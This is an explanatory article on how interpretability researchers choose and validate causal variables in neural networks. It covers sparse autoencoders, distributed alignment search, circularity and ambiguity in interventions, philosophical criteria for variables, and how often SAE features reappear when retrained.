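# Choosing causal variables when a model's features are themselves inferred

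## What does a causal analysis of a neural network need before it can start?

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word. Interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained network produces its outputs. In much of their work, they change something inside the network, watch the output, and conclude that some internal quantity causes some behaviour. To specify that quantity, they need causal variables, which are units that can take values, be set from outside, and affect other units. In most sciences, the variables are defined before the causal analysis begins, but a neural network provides only activations, the vectors of numbers it computes at each layer for each position in the input. Researchers therefore usually infer the variables first, using more machine learning, and then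 draw causal conclusions about them.

### Structural causal models and causal discovery

The usual formal tool is the structural causal model: a list of variables and, for each variable, a function that computes its value from the variables that directly cause it. In the notation of *D'ya like DAGs?* (2021), a survey of the field,

$$x_i = f_i(pa_i, u_i)$$

where $pa_i$ stands for the direct causes of $x_i$ (its "parents" in the causal graph) and $u_i$ for outside influences that the model leaves unexplained. To intervene on a variable is to delete its function and put a constant in its place, while every other function stays as it was. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this operation as $do(x)$.

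A garden can be described with three variables: whether it rains on a given day, whether the sprinkler runs, and whether the lawn is wet. The gardener runs the sprinkler only on dry days, and either rain or the sprinkler will wet the lawn. A diary of the garden will show that the sprinkler never runs on rainy days, but that alone doesn't show whether rain keeps the sprinkler off or the sprinkler keeps the rain away. A neighbour can find out by switching the sprinkler on whatever the weather, which replaces the sprinkler's old function (on if dry) with a constant (on). It rains exactly as often as before, so the sprinkler doesn't keep the rain away, and rain must be what kept the sprinkler off.

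Causal discovery tries to find out which variables cause which, using observations, interventions or both. Interventions are more reliable, but Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, point out that interventions are often difficult or impossible, and the methods they review use observations. In either case, the researcher starts with a set of variables and discovers the causal relations between them. For example, a researcher studying what makes a lawn wet might start with rain, the sprinkler and the lawn as variables. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) identifies this starting point as an assumption of the traditional methods, and *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) adds that real observations usually do not come divided into such variables. A photograph of a garden consists of a few million pixel values,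 none of which represents rain by itself.

### A system whose wiring is no secret

With a neural network, the difficulty lies in choosing the variables, because the source code already specifies the arrows. Every number the network computes is a known function of earlier numbers. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) therefore says that "the compute graph is the causal graph". *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a small example: an input $X$, two layers $H_1 = f_1(X)$ and $H_2 = f_2(H_1)$, and an output $Y = f_3(H_2)$. Only the choice of input is random. A neuron is one coordinate of a layer such as $H_2$, and a researcher who sets it to zero intervenes in the same sense as the neighbour. The researcher can also run the same input twice with a single number changed, which nobody can do with a garden or a patient.

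Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, give a simple case. A language model reads "The teacher", and the researcher records how strongly it favours "are" over "is" as the next word (the difference in log probability). Call that number $m$. The researcher then runs "The teacher" again, but sets one neuron to the value $\mathbf{a}_{\text{patch}}$ that it takes on "The teachers". The resulting change in $m$,

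$$\text{IE} = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid do(\mathbf{a} = \mathbf{a}_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}}),$$

is the neuron's indirect effect on the choice of verb.

A complete causal model of the network exists from the start, and each experiment on it takes little compute, but the model is too large for a person to take in. Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, has 239,616 neurons in its multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks alone, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). The MLP block is the part of each layer that processes every position of the text separately. The open question is which coarser variables to use to describe the network.

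*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the candidates. A network has few layers, so even slow methods can test all of them, but each layer carries so much information that learning "layer 8 matters" explains little. Attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, are also easy to list, though a single head nearly always does several jobs. Neurons are finer-grained, and a researcher can still test them one at a time, but not in every combination, because $n$ neurons form $2^n$ groups. Directions are weighted sums of neurons, such as $d = \alpha a_i + \beta a_j + \dots + b$. There are infinitely many of them, and the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are not part of the original network, so they have to be learned.

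### Why many researchers gave up on single neurons

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. This makes them hard to use as causal variables, even though they seem the obvious choice. Mueller and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. Setting it to zero would disturb all three, and the experimenter could not tell which of them had changed the output.

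The favoured explanation is superposition, in which an activation with $n$ coordinates can hold many more than $n$ concepts if each concept has its own direction and only a few are present in any one input. In a plane, only two directions can be at right angles to each other. A third has to overlap with them, so measuring the third concept also picks up a little of the other two. This interference seldom matters if the concepts seldom occur together, so the network can store three concepts in two neurons, with each neuron carrying part of several concepts.

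Superposition presupposes the linear representation hypothesis, the view that a network encodes each concept in a direction or linear subspace of its activations. A linear subspace is a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space through the origin. A neuron is a direction that runs along a coordinate axis. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) places the hypothesis between a stricter view, that neurons are the natural units, and a looser one, that information may sit in arbitrary curved regions of the activation space. Most current methods for inferring variables rely on the linear view. The two main methods are the sparse autoencoder and the alignment map.

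### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that learns to rebuild activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, an activation $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ coordinates goes through an encoder,

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}}),$$

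which returns $m$ numbers, most of them zero. The decoder then turns these back into an approximation of the activation:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}.$$

The number $m$ is the dictionary size. Column $i$ of $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in activation space, and this decoder direction together with the activation value $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ makes up one SAE feature. Training minimises a loss with two terms added together. One is the squared rebuilding error, $\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2$. The other is a sparsity penalty, $\lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}))$, in which $S$ grows as more features switch on. Some versions add a further term, described below. Without some pressure towards sparsity the exercise would be pointless, since an SAE with at least as many features as there are coordinates could simply copy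 its input. The coefficient $\lambda$ fixes how much rebuilding error the researcher will accept for a shorter list of active features.

The function $\sigma$ and the penalty $S$ come in several designs. In the ReLU design, $\sigma$ turns negative numbers into zero and $S$ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute activation values. Researchers use L1 in place of the number of active features, which is what they care about, because that count gives gradient descent no useful gradient. But L1 pushes down every activation value, including those that were right, and so harms the reconstruction. Halving every activation value and doubling the length of every decoder direction also halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction or the number of active features. Designers prevent this by fixing the length of every decoder direction at one.

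TopK keeps the $k$ largest activation values for each input and sets the others to zero, so it doesn't need the penalty. The researcher can set the sparsity exactly, but every input gets the same number of features, however simple or complicated it is. TopK training usually adds an auxiliary loss to revive features that no longer activate on any input.

Leask and colleagues used eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model whose activations have 768 coordinates. The dictionaries ranged from 768 to 98,304 features, and on average between 35 and 44 features were active at a time.

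The loss does not measure what the network later does with $\mathbf{x}$, so Mueller and colleagues class SAEs as correlational. The causal analysis comes after training. A researcher reads the passages on which a feature is active, gives it a label such as "plural subject", changes its activation, adds the pieces back together and runs the rest of the network. Marks and colleagues include the leftover error as a separate term, so that the pieces sum to $\mathbf{x}$ exactly. In their SAEs, the error made up 1–15% of the variance.

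There is some evidence that SAE features make better variables than neurons. Crowdworkers in a study by Marks and colleagues rated features as significantly more interpretable. In Pythia-70M, a small research model, fewer than 100 features also accounted for most of the model's performance at matching verbs to subjects, while it took around 1,500 neurons to account for half. That comparison favors the features a little, because the researchers kept the error terms in the circuit, and the model's performance dropped severely when they removed the error terms in its main information channel.

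Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) have since reported, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and that about 100 of them suffice to control behaviour on the same subject-verb benchmark. The results may differ partly because Marks and colleagues counted any coordinate of an activation as a neuron, whereas Arora and colleagues looked at the units inside MLP blocks. Cammarata has also proposed that much polysemanticity is only apparent, and comes from neurons generalising across patterns that are in fact related. This proposal motivates *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026). The case against using neurons is therefore weaker than it seemed in 2024, and a researcher who picks SAE features as variables now needs to justify the choice.

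### Interchange interventions and alignment maps

A researcher can use an SAE without any prior idea of what the network is doing. A researcher who does have an idea can instead write it down as an algorithm, in the form of a small structural causal model with its own intermediate variables. The next step is to test whether some part of the network's activation plays the role of each variable.

Sutter and colleagues use prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Their algorithm has a single intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the other name. A second prompt of the same form could be about Tom and Anna, in that order, with Tom doing the giving, so that the answer is "Anna". An interchange intervention runs the network on the Juana prompt but replaces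 part of its activation with the value that part takes on the Tom prompt. If the replaced part carries only the intermediate variable, the network should answer "Kristi", as if the names were still Juana and Kristi but the person named first had done the giving. The test is informative because neither prompt produces that answer without the intervention.

Researchers repeat the interchange intervention over many pairs of prompts. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. If the effect of every intervention on the network matches that of the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

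The researcher still has to choose which part of the activation to replace. A list of neurons would be enough if the algorithm's variables lined up with neurons. If the variables lie along directions that combine several neurons, the researcher first has to re-express the activation in new coordinates, some of which match the variables. The function that does this is called the alignment map. It must be invertible so that, after the swap, the researcher can convert the altered coordinates back into an activation that the rest of the network can process. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) also describes extra coordinates for activity that has no bearing on the algorithm's variables.

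Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. DAS uses a rotation as the map and learns it by gradient descent. It rotates the activations from both prompts, copies the chosen coordinates from one to the other, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts the rotation to bring the output closer to the algorithm's prediction. The network and the algorithm stay fixed during training.

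They explain the point of rotating with a network of two neurons that computes "p and q". With inputs of 0 for false and 1 for true, the neurons are

$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2 \sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1 \sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ,$$

and the network answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. It gets all four cases right. The natural guess is that $h_1$ stands for p and $h_2$ for q. To test it, run the network on (false, true), where $h_1 = -0.34$ and $h_2 = 0.94$, and give $h_1$ the value 0.60 that it has on (true, true). The algorithm now has two true inputs and predicts "true". The network's sum is 1.54, so it answers "false", and the guess fails. But rotate the pair $(h_1, h_2)$ back by 20° and the new coordinates are simply $x_1$ and $x_2$. Swap the first of these, rotate forward again, and the sum comes to 1.88: "true", as predicted. The algorithm had been there all along,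 in coordinates that no neuron-by-neuron search would have tried.

The advantage carried over to a trained network. On a task that asks whether two pairs of objects are alike in being equal or unequal, DAS reached an IIA of 100% for an algorithm that computes each pair's equality separately. The best match that a search over groups of neurons could find was 60%, on a task where guessing gets half the answers right. (The DAS figure is the best of three runs, on the data that trained the rotation.)

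Their other experiment used BERT, an older language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". The algorithm had a variable for whether the first word entails the second, and DAS found a part of the activation that matched it with an IIA of 100%. Geiger and colleagues then trained a second rotation inside that part, which split it almost perfectly into two pieces, one for the identity of each word. They concluded that the supposed entailment variable actually stored the identities of the two words. A researcher who had stopped after the first rotation would have reported entailment as the causal variable, with the 100% IIA as evidence.

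In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) raise a related worry about SAEs: training yields a sparse basis that reconstructs the activations well, but this doesn't show that the basis is unique. Identifiability is the problem of whether the evidence and the stated assumptions determine the variables at all, and neither low reconstruction error nor high IIA is enough on its own to establish it. This leaves open what a causal claim means when its variables come from such a procedure.

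## Where is the circularity when the variables are themselves inferred?

Building variables out of a network's activations, and then going back to the same network to show that they matter, looks circular. The charge runs together four problems:

- The causal graph depends on the coordinates in which the researcher describes the activations.
- The same data may both choose the variables and test the claims about them.
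- An instruction to set an inferred variable may leave open which underlying state the network should end up in.
- In alignment search, training maximises a score, and the researcher then offers that score as evidence.

The danger of a vicious circle is greatest in alignment search. The other three problems mostly require different kinds of care.

### When is a circle vicious?

A circle is vicious when the conclusion would have been supported whatever the facts were. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) constructs an exact case and introduces it with a conversation. Omar has measured two correlated quantities, P and Q, and wants to know which causes which. Sofia is sure that P causes Q, and predicts that if he sets Q to 5, P will keep varying as before. Omar tries an action that fixes Q at 5, but it also fixes P at 1. Sofia tells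 him that he must have intervened on P as well, and should try again without disturbing it. When he eventually finds an action that leaves P alone, she declares her model confirmed.

Her prediction could not have failed, because she would have rejected any action that produced a different result. It would also have succeeded if Q caused P. Jørgensen and colleagues prove more generally that if an action counts as an intervention only when it changes exactly what the model allows an intervention to change, then every causal model that fits the passive observations also passes every interventional test. They also prove that no interpretation of "intervention" can both meet four natural requirements and avoid this circularity, and they examine five interpretations that avoid it by giving up some of the requirements.

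The same thing can happen with an SAE feature. Suppose a researcher increases a feature labelled "plural subject", the verb stays singular, and the researcher decides that the change must have disturbed other features too. That may well be true, but if the only sign of a clean intervention is that the verb changes as expected, the label can never be shown to be wrong. With a network, the researcher can easily avoid this by writing down the arithmetic beforehand (add three times this direction at this layer) and accepting the result, whatever it is.

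### The graph depends on the coordinates

Suppose that two numbers inside a network, $A$ and $B$, vary independently across inputs, with variances 4 and 1. The output is $Y = A$, so $B$ has no effect on it. A method for inferring variables returns two mixtures instead:

$$U = \frac{A+B}{\sqrt2}, \qquad V = \frac{A-B}{\sqrt2}.$$

$U$ and $V$ preserve all the information in $A$ and $B$, since $A = (U+V)/\sqrt2$ and $B = (U-V)/\sqrt2$, but they give a different causal graph. The original graph had one arrow and a variable with no effect on the output. The new one has two arrows, because $Y = 0.71\,U + 0.71\,V$, and a correlation to explain. $U$ and $V$ each have variance 2.5 and their covariance is 1.5, so they correlate at 0.6, and a discovery method that uses observational data will link them.

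Experiments on $U$ and $V$ do not show that $A$ and $B$ would have been the better choice. When the researcher raises $U$ by 1 and holds $V$ fixed, $Y$ rises by 0.71, and raising $V$ by 1 with $U$ fixed has the same effect. The model over $U$ and $V$ is true, and these results confirm it. They also correct the estimate of 1.13 that a researcher would have reached by only observing $U$ and $Y$, which is too high because $V$ tends to rise along with $U$.

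*Variable Definition and Causal Inference* (Spirtes, 2007) made this argument long before anyone applied it to language models. It describes two unconnected particles by their positions, $P_1$ and $P_2$, and then redescribes them by $C = 2P_1 + P_2$ and $D = P_1 + 2P_2$. The positions are independent, but $C$ and $D$ are correlated, although neither causes the other and there is no hidden common cause. The redescription also changes what counts as a local action. If the particles are at 2 and 3, moving the first one to 0 changes $C$ from 7 to 3 and $D$ from 8 to 6, so someone who thinks in terms of $C$ and $D$ will regard this as an intervention on two variables. Conversely, changing $C$ alone requires moving both particles.

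The obvious reason to prefer the positions is that the particles are in different places. A single push can move one particle, while changing $C$ alone would take coordinated pushes in two places. Spirtes grants this but doubts that it helps much in general, because properties such as GDP and inflation don't occupy separate regions of space. Spatial separation helps even less in a neural network, where a program can move an activation along any direction as easily as it can change one neuron.

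Some theorems recover hidden factors from interventions, but only from interventions on the factors themselves. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023), for instance, requires a perfect intervention on each one. Setting $U$ moves $A$ and $B$ together, so it is not such an intervention. *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* (2023) proves for linear models that, under weaker assumptions, even interventions on single hidden factors can leave an ambiguity.

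Choosing $A$ and $B$ therefore takes a further standard, such as sparsity: $A$ and $B$ need only one arrow into $Y$, while $U$ and $V$ need two. But $A$ and $A+B$ also need only one, so sparsity selects $A$ but doesn't determine the second variable. Requiring the two variables to be uncorrelated would then determine it. That requirement isn't enough by itself either, because if $A$ is divided by 2 so that both variances are 1, every rotation of the pair gives uncorrelated coordinates. SAE training also rewards a different kind of sparsity, since few active features per input need not mean few arrows in the causal graph.

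"Raising $U$ by 1 with $V$ held fixed raises $Y$ by 0.71" is a true causal claim about the network, even though it depends on the choice of coordinates. The reasoning becomes viciously circular when a researcher offers that result as evidence that $U$ and $V$ are the variables the network really uses, because any other invertible choice of variables would have passed the same test.

### Choosing and testing on the same data

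The larger the dictionary, the more features will appear to matter by chance. If none of the 98,304 features in Leask and colleagues' largest dictionary affected some behaviour, and a researcher tested each one at the usual 5% level, about 4,900 would still pass. The fifty strongest would appear to have strong effects if the researcher measured those effects on the same prompts used to select the features. Joshi and colleagues note that this is a known hazard of testing many hypotheses in high-dimensional data and is not specific to neural networks. They also cite a finding that automatically written explanations of features can score highly even on random structure.

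SAE training itself introduces little circularity, because its loss doesn't refer to the behaviour under study. The circularity arises later, when a researcher selects features for their effect on a set of prompts, or labels a feature after reading the passages that activate it, and then tests the claim on the same material. Sample splitting, a long-established statistical method in which the researcher chooses features using one set of prompts and tests them on another, removes most of it.

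But fresh data can't repair a feature that was already mixed, and more data can make the problem worse. In *From Tokens to Policy*, Cadei, Otchere and colleagues (2026) use SAE features as candidate causes in a different field. They want to know which characteristics of a place make an anti-poverty programme more effective, and they take many of the candidates from satellite images. The right policy depends on which variable is the cause. A programme might work better where roads are dense only because roads tend to lead to markets, in which case building a road to a place without a market wouldn't help the programme.

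Cadei and colleagues checked the approach on photographs of faces, where they could simulate the treatment and so knew the answer. Of the 9,216 candidate SAE features, two were correct, one for wearing a hat and one for wearing eyeglasses. When they tested each feature separately, a larger sample led to more false discoveries. Nearly every feature was at least slightly related to the hat or the glasses, and with enough data each of these relationships became statistically significant. The tests gave real evidence that each feature was related to a cause, but that is a much weaker claim than that the feature is itself a cause.

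Their own method instead looks for features that still add something after accounting for those already selected. It found the right two more reliably as the sample grew. However, its guarantee depends on the assumption that, for each real cause, one feature captures everything the dictionary carries about it. Researchers can check this for concepts they have labels for, such as hats, but have to assume it for the rest. A second sample also doesn't show whether another seed or a larger dictionary would have produced the same features to choose from.

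### What does it mean to set an inferred variable?

Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a single cause of heart disease. It is in fact the sum of two kinds: LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which helps to prevent it. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, use this to show how an intervention can be ambiguous, with invented numbers:

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
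|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 40% |
| high | low | medium | 10% |
| low | high | medium | 80% |
| high | high | high | 30% |

Setting total cholesterol to "medium" gives a risk of either 10% or 80%, depending on how one does it. In the example population, where 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, the overall risk is about 48%, so the same instruction could help or harm people. People whose total is medium without intervention have a risk of about 61%, which is not the effect of either way of setting it.

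A randomised trial would not reveal the problem. A trial of a drug that raises HDL would give a result of 10%, and so would a repetition with the same drug. Spirtes and Scheines call such a result misleading, because nothing in the trial indicates that another drug would have given a different one.

Whether the ambiguity matters depends on the outcome being studied. In their second example, the risk of heart disease is 10% when total cholesterol is low, 30% when it is medium and 80% when it is high, regardless of which kind makes up the total. Setting the total to medium therefore has a definite effect on heart disease. But it has no definite effect on another disease in the example, whose risk is 20% with low HDL and 90% with high HDL.

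An SAE feature can have the same problem. Its value depends on a single weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, and in GPT-2 Small, fixing that sum leaves 767 dimensions in which the activation can still vary. Any of those activations would satisfy the instruction "set the feature to 5". We could reach one by adding a multiple of the decoder direction, or a different one by copying the activation from another input on which the feature equals 5. The two may have quite different effects on the rest of the network.

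Holding everything else fixed removes the ambiguity, but the resulting intervention depends on which other variables are listed. Suppose a researcher raises $U$ from the earlier example by 1. If they hold $V$ fixed, $Y$ rises by 0.71. If they hold $B$ fixed, all of the change has to come from $A$, and $Y$ rises by 1.41. If they hold $A$ fixed, $Y$ doesn't change. Spirtes gives a similar case with two binary variables and a third that records whether they differ. Changing the third means flipping one of the other two, but the description doesn't specify which. For SAE features, the list is the rest of the dictionary, so changing a feature that activates on the same inputs in two dictionaries may still be a different intervention in each.

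Steering adds a multiple of a decoder direction to the activation while the network runs. The operation is well defined, but a researcher can misdescribe what it changes. If the direction mixes plural subjects with formal language, steering along it changes both, so calling it "the plural feature" is inaccurate. Repeating the experiment along the same direction won't reveal the mistake, because it will give the same result every time, just as repeating a cholesterol trial with the same drug would. A better test is to produce the same feature value in several different ways and check whether the outputs agree.

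This third problem makes a claim indefinite rather than circular. The solution is to report the operation (which vector, how much of it, at which layer, with what held fixed) and to extend the claim to the feature in general only when other ways of setting the feature have the same effect.

### When the training score is also the evidence

Distributed alignment search trains its rotation to raise the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), and the researcher then reports the same accuracy as evidence that the network implements the algorithm. Part of the worry is again just the reuse of data. Testing on new prompts can address that part, because a rotation that had merely memorised its training pairs would score badly on new ones.

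A high IIA on new prompts is better evidence, but training has still searched for whichever map makes the hypothesis look true. The strength of that evidence depends on how high an IIA the same search would have reached if the hypothesis were false. A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so that fit is no evidence of a linear relationship, but the same fit to two hundred points would be hard to get by luck. Similarly, a high IIA is weaker evidence when the map is more flexible. A rotation can only swap flat subspaces, which gives a false algorithm some chance to fail. With no restriction on the map, almost any algorithm can reach a perfect score on almost any network, so using the score to support the hypothesis is viciously circular.

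Even a restricted search can end in a tie between variables. *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* (2023) describes a method that compresses a detailed causal model into a few high-level variables by minimising a loss, which measures how much the effects of interventions differ between the two models. In one of its examples, a chain of causes runs through $X_2$ and then $X_3$ to the outcome, and the experimenter intervenes on $X_2$ but never on $X_3$. Either variable can serve as the single high-level cause with zero loss, because every intervention reaches the outcome through both. There are sensible reasons to choose either one, since $X_3$ predicts the outcome better and the experimenter actually changed $X_2$, but those reasons don't come from the loss.

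Geiger and colleagues tested a rival hypothesis and found that the supposed entailment variable in BERT did not really represent entailment. The IIA was already perfect, so they could not have learned this from a higher score.

Low scores also carry a risk, because a researcher can respond to one by trying another layer, a larger subspace or a longer training run. Each of these may be reasonable, but a researcher who hasn't decided beforehand what would count as failure is doing what Sofia did when she sent Omar back to try again.

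### What philosophers ask of a variable

Much of the philosophical debate about variables starts from James Woodward's interventionist account of causation, on which, roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that the account has no effective constraints on which variables may appear in it, so it can't explain why the abstract explanations of psychology or economics should ever be better than more detailed ones.

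A common constraint is that a variable may serve as a cause only if interventions on it are well defined. *Well-defined interventions and causal variable choice* lists Woodward and several applied causal inference researchers as supporters of this constraint. Total cholesterol fails to meet it because interventions on total cholesterol are ambiguous. According to the same paper, the ambiguity would remain even without confounding or random error. This matters for neural networks, where researchers can remove both and might otherwise assume that doing so is enough.

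Woodward lists more criteria. He favours variables that people can set independently of one another and can manipulate and measure in practice, and whose causal relations are sparse and stable. $U$ and $V$ do well on all of these except sparsity, because a program can read them and set them separately, and their effect on $Y$ never varies. Requiring that a variable can be manipulated in practice rules out many strange candidates in a laboratory, but almost none in a network.

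In *Green and grue causal variables* (2016), Eberhardt takes up Spirtes's argument. The title alludes to Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to green things examined before some date and to blue things otherwise. Any evidence collected before that date that emeralds are green supports equally well the claim that they are grue. Eberhardt extends Spirtes's result about redescription to linear structural equation models in general, then considers how far the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler systems, can help us choose between descriptions. He remarks that the difficulty may look somewhat forced in Spirtes's small example but is quite general.

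Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021), in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, show that ill-defined variables can lead standard discovery methods to wrong conclusions, in addition to making interventions ambiguous. They propose detecting such variables by expressing the data in terms of statistically independent components.

Another response is to accept that causal claims are relative to a set of variables. Woodward first defined causation this way, but later gave a general definition without the relativity: X is a cause of Y if it counts as one in at least one set of variables. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) defends the original version. The example with $A$ and $B$ suggests a reason to keep the relativity. $B$ has no effect on $Y$ relative to $\{A, B\}$, but it does relative to $\{U, B\}$, because $Y = \sqrt2\,U - B$ and raising $B$ with $U$ held fixed lowers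 $Y$. If one favourable set were enough, and no rule excluded sets like $\{U, B\}$, the idle variable $B$ would count as a cause of $Y$. It therefore seems wise to include the set of variables in the claim, and to say that a feature affects an output relative to a particular dictionary.

Causal feature learning, the most constructive proposal, builds the variables from their effects. In *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015) start from the pixels of an image and a behaviour it provokes in a person, an animal or a machine. Two images belong to the same class if presenting either one gives the same probability of the behaviour, and the visual cause is the variable that records the class. Chalupka et al. prove a theorem that lets a researcher rely mostly on passive observations, then use a small number of experiments to separate causes from mere correlates.

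Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016) applied a version of the method to wind and sea surface temperature over the equatorial Pacific. It identified El Niño and La Niña, the ocean's warm and cool phases, without any record of when they had occurred. Grouping the temperature maps by similarity alone did not find them, and neither did grouping the wind and temperature maps together. Because nobody had intervened on the Pacific, Chalupka and colleagues were careful about how far the result supports a causal reading.

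This approach gives sensible answers in the earlier examples. It would put the two kinds of "medium" cholesterol in separate classes when their risks are 10% and 80%, and would merge them when both are 30%. In the small network, all states with the same $A$ give the same $Y$, so the method would return $A$ and drop $B$. However, the variable now affects the outcome by construction, so the empirical findings are which states belong together and whether the classes hold up on new cases. The variable is also specific to one outcome. If $Y$ were $A + B$, the method would have returned $U$, up to scale. A language model assigns probabilities to tens of thousands of possible next words, and if the classes required all of them to match exactly, nearly every activation would get its own class. A researcher therefore has to choose a coarser outcome, such as singular versus plural verbs, and that choice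 shapes the variable.

### Doesn't every science infer its variables?

One could fairly make the same complaints about any science. Psychologists infer extraversion from questionnaires, and Spirtes asks whether such traits are really mixtures of others. fMRI researchers group thousands of tiny brain regions into larger ones before studying how the larger regions affect each other, and he raises the same doubt about those groups. Both fields still make causal claims, and interpretability researchers needn't stop making them just because their variables are inferred.

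In one respect they are much better off, because their interventions are exact and repeatable on the same input. Many of the disputes about whether an intervention took place, including Omar and Sofia's, disappear if the researcher describes the intervention as a change to an activation.

The disadvantage is that the variable usually can't be measured independently. Doctors sorted out the cholesterol problem because they could measure LDL and HDL separately. With an SAE feature, the encoder both defines the variable and measures it, so there is nothing to check the measurement against. Joshi and colleagues stress that interpretability lacks true concept labels, and argue that what researchers can discover depends on the interactions available to them. They give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at the filings or weighing them won't reveal the difference,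 but a magnet will. For familiar concepts such as grammatical number, researchers have a comparable test, since they can write one prompt with a singular subject and one with a plural subject and see whether the feature's activation changes accordingly. For a feature that matches no concept anyone had in mind, the closest substitute for an independent measurement is a second dictionary trained on the same activations from a different seed.

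## Does a sparse autoencoder find the same features when it is retrained?

In the two main studies that retrained SAEs from different seeds, between 30% and about 75% of features reappeared, depending on the model, the SAE and the rule for deciding that two features are the same.

### Matching features across two runs

An SAE's features have no natural order, so researchers have to pair up the features from different runs before comparing them. They usually do this by the cosine similarity of the decoder directions, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2, two random directions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. The usual threshold for a match, 0.7, is therefore far above chance, but it still allows an angle of about 46° between the two directions.

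The simplest rule pairs each feature with its nearest neighbour in the other run. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose a feature counts as reappearing if its cosine with its match is at least 0.7. One run has features at 20° and −20° in a plane, and another has features at 0° and 70°. Both of the first run's features have a cosine of 0.94 with the feature at 0°, so both reappear under the nearest-neighbour rule. One-to-one matching can use the feature at 0° only once, so the algorithm pairs −20° with 0° and 20° with 70°. The second pair has a cosine of 0.64, which is below the threshold, so only half the features reappear.

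In practice the two rules give similar results. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the two rules' sets of matched features overlapped by 98%.

A decoder direction is only part of a feature, since the encoder determines when the feature is active. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) therefore match decoder directions and encoder directions separately. They count a feature as shared only if it has the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports a similarly strict measure alongside two looser ones. It also excludes features whose own encoder and decoder directions barely align before matching, which changes the percentage of features counted as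 shared.

### How many features come back?

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on an MLP block of Pythia-160M. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. Matched pairs of features from the two SAEs fell into two groups, one with high cosine similarity and one with low, and 42% of features counted as shared. In SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on an MLP block of Meta's Llama 3 8B, 30% counted as shared.

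They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, making nine in total. On average, about 35% of the features in one run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that reaches zero, so a few extra runs are unlikely to complete the list of features.

Many of the unmatched features looked sensible, so a good label doesn't guarantee that another run will find the same feature. One unmatched feature was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a model given only that description could predict where the feature was active with a score of 0.87 out of 1. Yet when this feature was compared with the one it was paired with in the other run, their cosine similarity was only 0.10.

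Gerasimov and colleagues used enough seeds to measure how often each feature reappears. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at a time. They chose one run as the anchor and counted, for each of its features, how many of the other 95 runs contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's own.

On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were "stable", reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were "unstable", reappearing in at most 5%. The remaining 38% fell in between and must have reappeared about 60% of the time to give that overall average. Gerasimov and colleagues nevertheless describe the middle as thinly populated, and their histogram does peak at the two ends. Another of their tables gives 45% stable and 8% unstable for the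 same layer and dictionary size, so the exact split is uncertain.

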